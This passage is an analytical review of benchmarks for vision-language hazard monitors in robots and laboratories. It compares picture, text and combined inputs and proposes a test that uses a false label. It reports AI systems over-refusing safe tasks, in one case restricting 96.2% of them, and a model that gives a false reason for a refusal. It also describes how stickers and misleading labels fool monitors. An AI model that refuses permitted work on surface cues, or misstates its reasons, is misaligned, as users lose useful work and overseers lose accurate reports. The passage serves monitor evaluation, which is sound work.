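| Qwen3-VL-32B | Picture and text | 0.833 | 0.138 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text only | 0.916 | 0.250 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Picture only | 0.242 | 0.126 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Picture and text | 0.867 | 0.150 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 1.000 | 0.304 | 0.696 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Picture only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Adding the picture to the text raised the difference by only 0.029 for the larger model and 0.021 for the smaller one. Recall alone would be misleading, because both models had higher recall from the text alone than from the text and picture together, and the smaller model had perfect recall from the picture alone only because it refused every time.

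The picture did cut false alarms by about half, which Chen and colleagues interpret as better precision. But the monitors also missed more dangers, so they may just have become less ready to refuse. A measure from signal detection theory can separate the two explanations:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve. Under the usual assumptions, d′ stays the same if a monitor only changes how readily it refuses, and rises if it gets better at telling dangerous scenes from safe ones. For Qwen3-VL-32B, d′ is 2.06 with the picture and 2.05 without it, so by this measure the picture hardly helped the monitor tell the scenes apart.

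Fewer false alarms may still matter more than the small difference suggests, because most household tasks are safe. If 10 of 1,000 tasks were dangerous, the larger model would catch about nine from the text alone and wrongly stop 248 safe tasks. With both the text and the picture, it would catch about eight and wrongly stop 137. But the monitor also gives a risk score, and requiring a higher score before refusing might achieve the same result without the picture.

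Chen and colleagues do not report how many scenes they used for this comparison. If they used 100 safe and 100 dangerous scenes, a difference of 0.695 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10, so gains of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

### Why the picture-only result is hard to interpret

Chen and colleagues do not explain how they filled the text fields in the picture-only and text-only tests. They describe the task name as optional, but the prompt template does not mark it that way. Without knowing what the prompt contained, we cannot be sure that the low picture-only scores show the monitors could not recognize danger by sight.

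If the instruction was removed along with the other text, the monitor could not know what the robot was about to do. A picture of a power bank, a tray and a cooktop looks the same whichever action comes next. Even a monitor with perfect vision would have to give the same answer for both versions, so the expected difference would be 0. In some pairs the objects seem to differ, such as a metal utensil near a socket in the dangerous version, which could explain why the larger model's difference was slightly above 0.

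The text-only result is easier to interpret. The written information alone was enough to separate most dangerous scenes from safe ones, whatever the exact fields were, so this test has visual leakage.

But naming the objects did not always help. With both inputs, Qwen3-VL-32B caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards, such as throwing a gold ring in the trash. In one example of discarding valuables, it judged the act harmless and gave it a risk score of only 0.10. A prompt that counted loss of property as harm might correct that judgment, but better vision would not.

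Tests of policies trained to refuse are also harder to interpret when the wording changes along with the danger. When Chen and colleagues added refusals to the training data, one policy's average completion rate on dangerous simulated tasks fell from 33% to 4%. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs whose safe and dangerous versions were easy to confuse. The policy may therefore have learned to refuse certain words or objects without learning what makes an action dangerous.

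### Laboratory hazards in pictures and in words

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, tested monitors meant to detect hazards already present in a laboratory, such as a chemical spill or torn gloves. Detecting these hazards does not require information about a planned action, so a picture-only test is fairer here than in HazardArena.

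The LabHazVision dataset began with 394 written scenarios. For each one, GPT-5 produced a scene graph, a structured description of the main objects, their states and their relations. An image generator then drew five pictures from each graph. Gemini 3 Pro removed the pictures it classified as not matching, which left 1,207 pictures of 362 scenarios, of which 37.4% were hazardous.

The performance measure, F1, combines recall R with precision P, the share of hazard warnings that were correct:

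F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model | Picture only | Description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Every model did better with the description than with the picture. A monitor that called every scene hazardous would have a precision of 0.374, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.54, so several of the picture-only scores are worse than they look. The scores also leave out answers in the wrong format, which made up 58% of Llama's picture-only answers.

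Most errors made from the picture alone were missed hazards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 47% of the hazardous scenes from the picture and 95% from the description, with precision above 0.9 in both cases. It could evidently classify the conditions as dangerous when they were described, but it often failed to detect them in the picture.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary safety knowledge but struggle to extract the relations between objects from pixels. That is plausible, but the description also made the monitor's task easier. The researchers had told GPT-5 to include only key objects and to represent the scenario's hazardous conditions. A monitor that reads "torn gloves" in a short list doesn't have to search a crowded room or decide which details matter.

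The descriptions in the table leave out a field for each object's inherent hazards, such as "flammable". Adding this field lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 from 0.93 to 0.87 and Llama's from 0.88 to 0.77. Their recall rose slightly, but Qwen's precision fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and Llama's from 0.86 to 0.64. The models seem to have treated the warning word as a sign that something was wrong, even though a flammable liquid in a closed bottle is not an incident.

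The prompts also differed. When the model received both the picture and the description, the researchers told it to rely on the picture and use the description only to confirm what was visible. This instruction may explain why adding the picture lowered the scores, so the lower scores do not show that pictures generally distract a monitor from a good description.

Pictures stayed in the dataset only if Gemini 3 Pro detected their hazards. This filter may have favored the Gemini models in the picture-only test, since Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the models tested. In a sample of 394 pictures, it had rejected 125 that human annotators accepted.

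When the researchers asked the models to write their own scene graph before answering, Claude's F1 score from the picture rose from 0.62 to 0.70. It missed 32% of hazards, down from 53%, but its precision fell from 0.94 to 0.73. Given the share of hazardous pictures, this means its false-positive rate rose from about 2% to 15%.

Training helped more. The researchers rewarded small models for writing a scene graph and classifying the scene correctly, while directing the models' attention to the relevant parts of the picture. On held-out generated pictures, the F1 of Qwen3.5-2B rose from 0.35 to 0.81. On real photographs, it found seven of 13 hazardous scenes, up from one, without false alarms on the eight safe ones. The set of real photographs is tiny, but the improvement suggests the pictures contained usable evidence that the original model missed.

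### Written hints in other agent safety tests

Cui, Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 1,632 robot tasks in *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026). The model must choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question or adding a precaution. A decision counts as correct only if the model also identifies any risk and proposes a suitable next step. Some tasks show one image and others a sequence.

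| Model | Task | Full input | Instruction only | Images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One image | 50.3% | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Sequence | 57.4% | 22.2% | 30.7% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | One image | 33.5% | 19.4% | 3.7% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Sequence | 16.9% | 12.8% | 8.7% |
| EmbodiSafety-4B | One image | 52.2% | 33.7% | 3.2% |
| EmbodiSafety-4B | Sequence | 27.4% | 21.1% | 5.6% |

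On the single-image tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost two thirds of its score without the image. Not all of that score is due to leakage, because a model should be able to refuse an openly harmful request without seeing the image. The image-only scores are low partly because most images appear with several instructions that call for different responses. On the sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35 points higher with the images than without them, so a benchmark can require visual evidence even when its instructions contain useful clues.

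The error rates in EmbodiSafety also show why recall alone can mislead. On the single-image tasks, RoboBrain2.0-3B proceeded without a required intervention only 1.1% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. But RoboBrain also restricted 96.2% of the tasks that were safe to carry out normally. Claude had a far better overall score, though it restricted 49.2% of those tasks, which is still a serious problem for a robot meant to be useful.

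Telling a model what is in the picture doesn't always help much. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) showed models a hand gesture, described the setting and asked for the right safety response. For example, a raised palm near a moving crane means the machine should stop. GPT-4o recognized 98.4% of the gestures but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Replacing the picture with a written description of the gesture raised the second figure to only 56.2%, and four other models gained between 0.4 and 3.2 points. Most of GPT-4o's errors therefore came after it had recognized the gesture.

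SafeGesture also shows that a model's text-only score can underestimate how much the text reveals about the answer. GPT-4o chose the right response 25.0% of the time when it was given only the setting. A rule that always gave the most common correct response for each setting was right 58.3% of the time, more often than any model that was given the picture. Kim and colleagues derived the rule from the test's answers, so its score is an upper limit for guessing from the setting. A model trained on similar examples could learn much of this pattern.

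Answer options can also contain hints. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to assess household hazards and tested them with multiple-choice and open questions. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on four-option questions from 63.0% to 96.0%, but human raters' score for its open answers rose only from 70.9 to 73.3. The open questions used different material, so the gains are not directly comparable. Still, the model may have learned to recognize the style of correct options, and running the same questions without the pictures would be an easy way to check.

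### How written hints distort the results in both directions

A test that names the hazard can make a monitor look more capable than it is. If developers test it on requests like "insert a fork into the power strip", a high score shows that it can identify the described action as dangerous. In use, someone might say "put this in there", and the monitor would have to recognize both objects. The danger may not be obvious even in a written request, and *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) attributes some failures of text-based guards to their reliance on surface keywords.

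An agent can also look less safe than it is because it failed to see a hazard that it would have avoided. Let n be the probability that the agent notices a hazard, a the probability that it acts safely after noticing, and b the probability that it acts safely without noticing. Its overall rate of safe behavior is:

s = n · a + (1 − n) · b

Suppose an agent notices hazards as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in LabHazVision, and that it avoids 98% of the hazards it notices (a figure made up for illustration) and none of the others. It would act safely in 46% of hazardous scenes with pictures (0.47 × 0.98) and 93% with descriptions (0.95 × 0.98). The lower score would come from noticing fewer hazards, so it would not mean that the agent cared less about safety. Training it to refuse more often could make it less useful without helping it see hazards. Similarly, a household robot that brings a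 knife because it misread a sticker has picked the wrong object, which is poor evidence that it would knowingly bring something dangerous.

The 46% would still be the relevant figure for deciding whether to use the agent in a laboratory, because a spill the agent misses is just as dangerous. The 93% would help developers decide what to fix. An evaluation that gives the agent a description can measure only the 93%.

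Pictures alone may be enough for some monitoring tasks. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found in three robot case studies that InternVL could give effective early warnings from visual input alone. Developers therefore have to measure the gap for their own task instead of assuming a monitor needs written help.

### A test with four conditions

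A minimal test can use pairs of scenes with the same neutral request, such as "Put the power bank on the surface in front of you." The surface is a tray in one scene and a hot cooktop in the other. The request stays in every condition, so the monitor always knows the planned action, but it doesn't reveal which scene is dangerous. Only the picture and a short label for the surface change:

1. Picture only: the monitor sees the scene but gets no label.
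2. Text only: it gets the correct label ("tray" or "hot cooktop") but no picture.
3. Both: it gets the picture and the correct label.
4. Both with a false label: it gets the picture with the label from the other scene.

The next table gives recall minus the false-positive rate for five idealized monitors. The picture determines which answers are correct in the fourth condition.

| Idealized monitor | Picture only | Text only | Both | Both, false label |
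|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the picture | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses only the label | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Uses either, follows the picture if they conflict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses either, follows the label if they conflict | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four monitors all score perfectly in the third condition, which resembles an ordinary safety test. Only the fourth condition, the false label, separates the third monitor from the fourth. The comparisons in HazardArena, LabHazVision and EmbodiSafety cover versions of the first three conditions but not the fourth. Zhang and colleagues tested computer agents with a version of the fourth by changing the text list and leaving the screenshot unchanged.

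Testers should report recall and the false-positive rate separately and word the task the same way in every condition. They should also use a separate category for cases where a monitor flags the conflict and stops for a human check, since that may be the best response to a false label.

Testers can also put the false label in the picture to check for vulnerability to typographic attacks. In an example from *SAVeS* (2026), a "DANGER" sticker made a model refuse a safe request it had previously carried out. Meaningless circles and image noise also caused wrong refusals in the same scene, so the test needs a control sticker with nonsense characters to isolate the effect of the word. *SAVeS* also describes a model that refused a request in a dangerous scene but named a hazard that wasn't there. Counting refusals alone would mark that response correct, so testers should also check whether the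 stated reason matches the scene.
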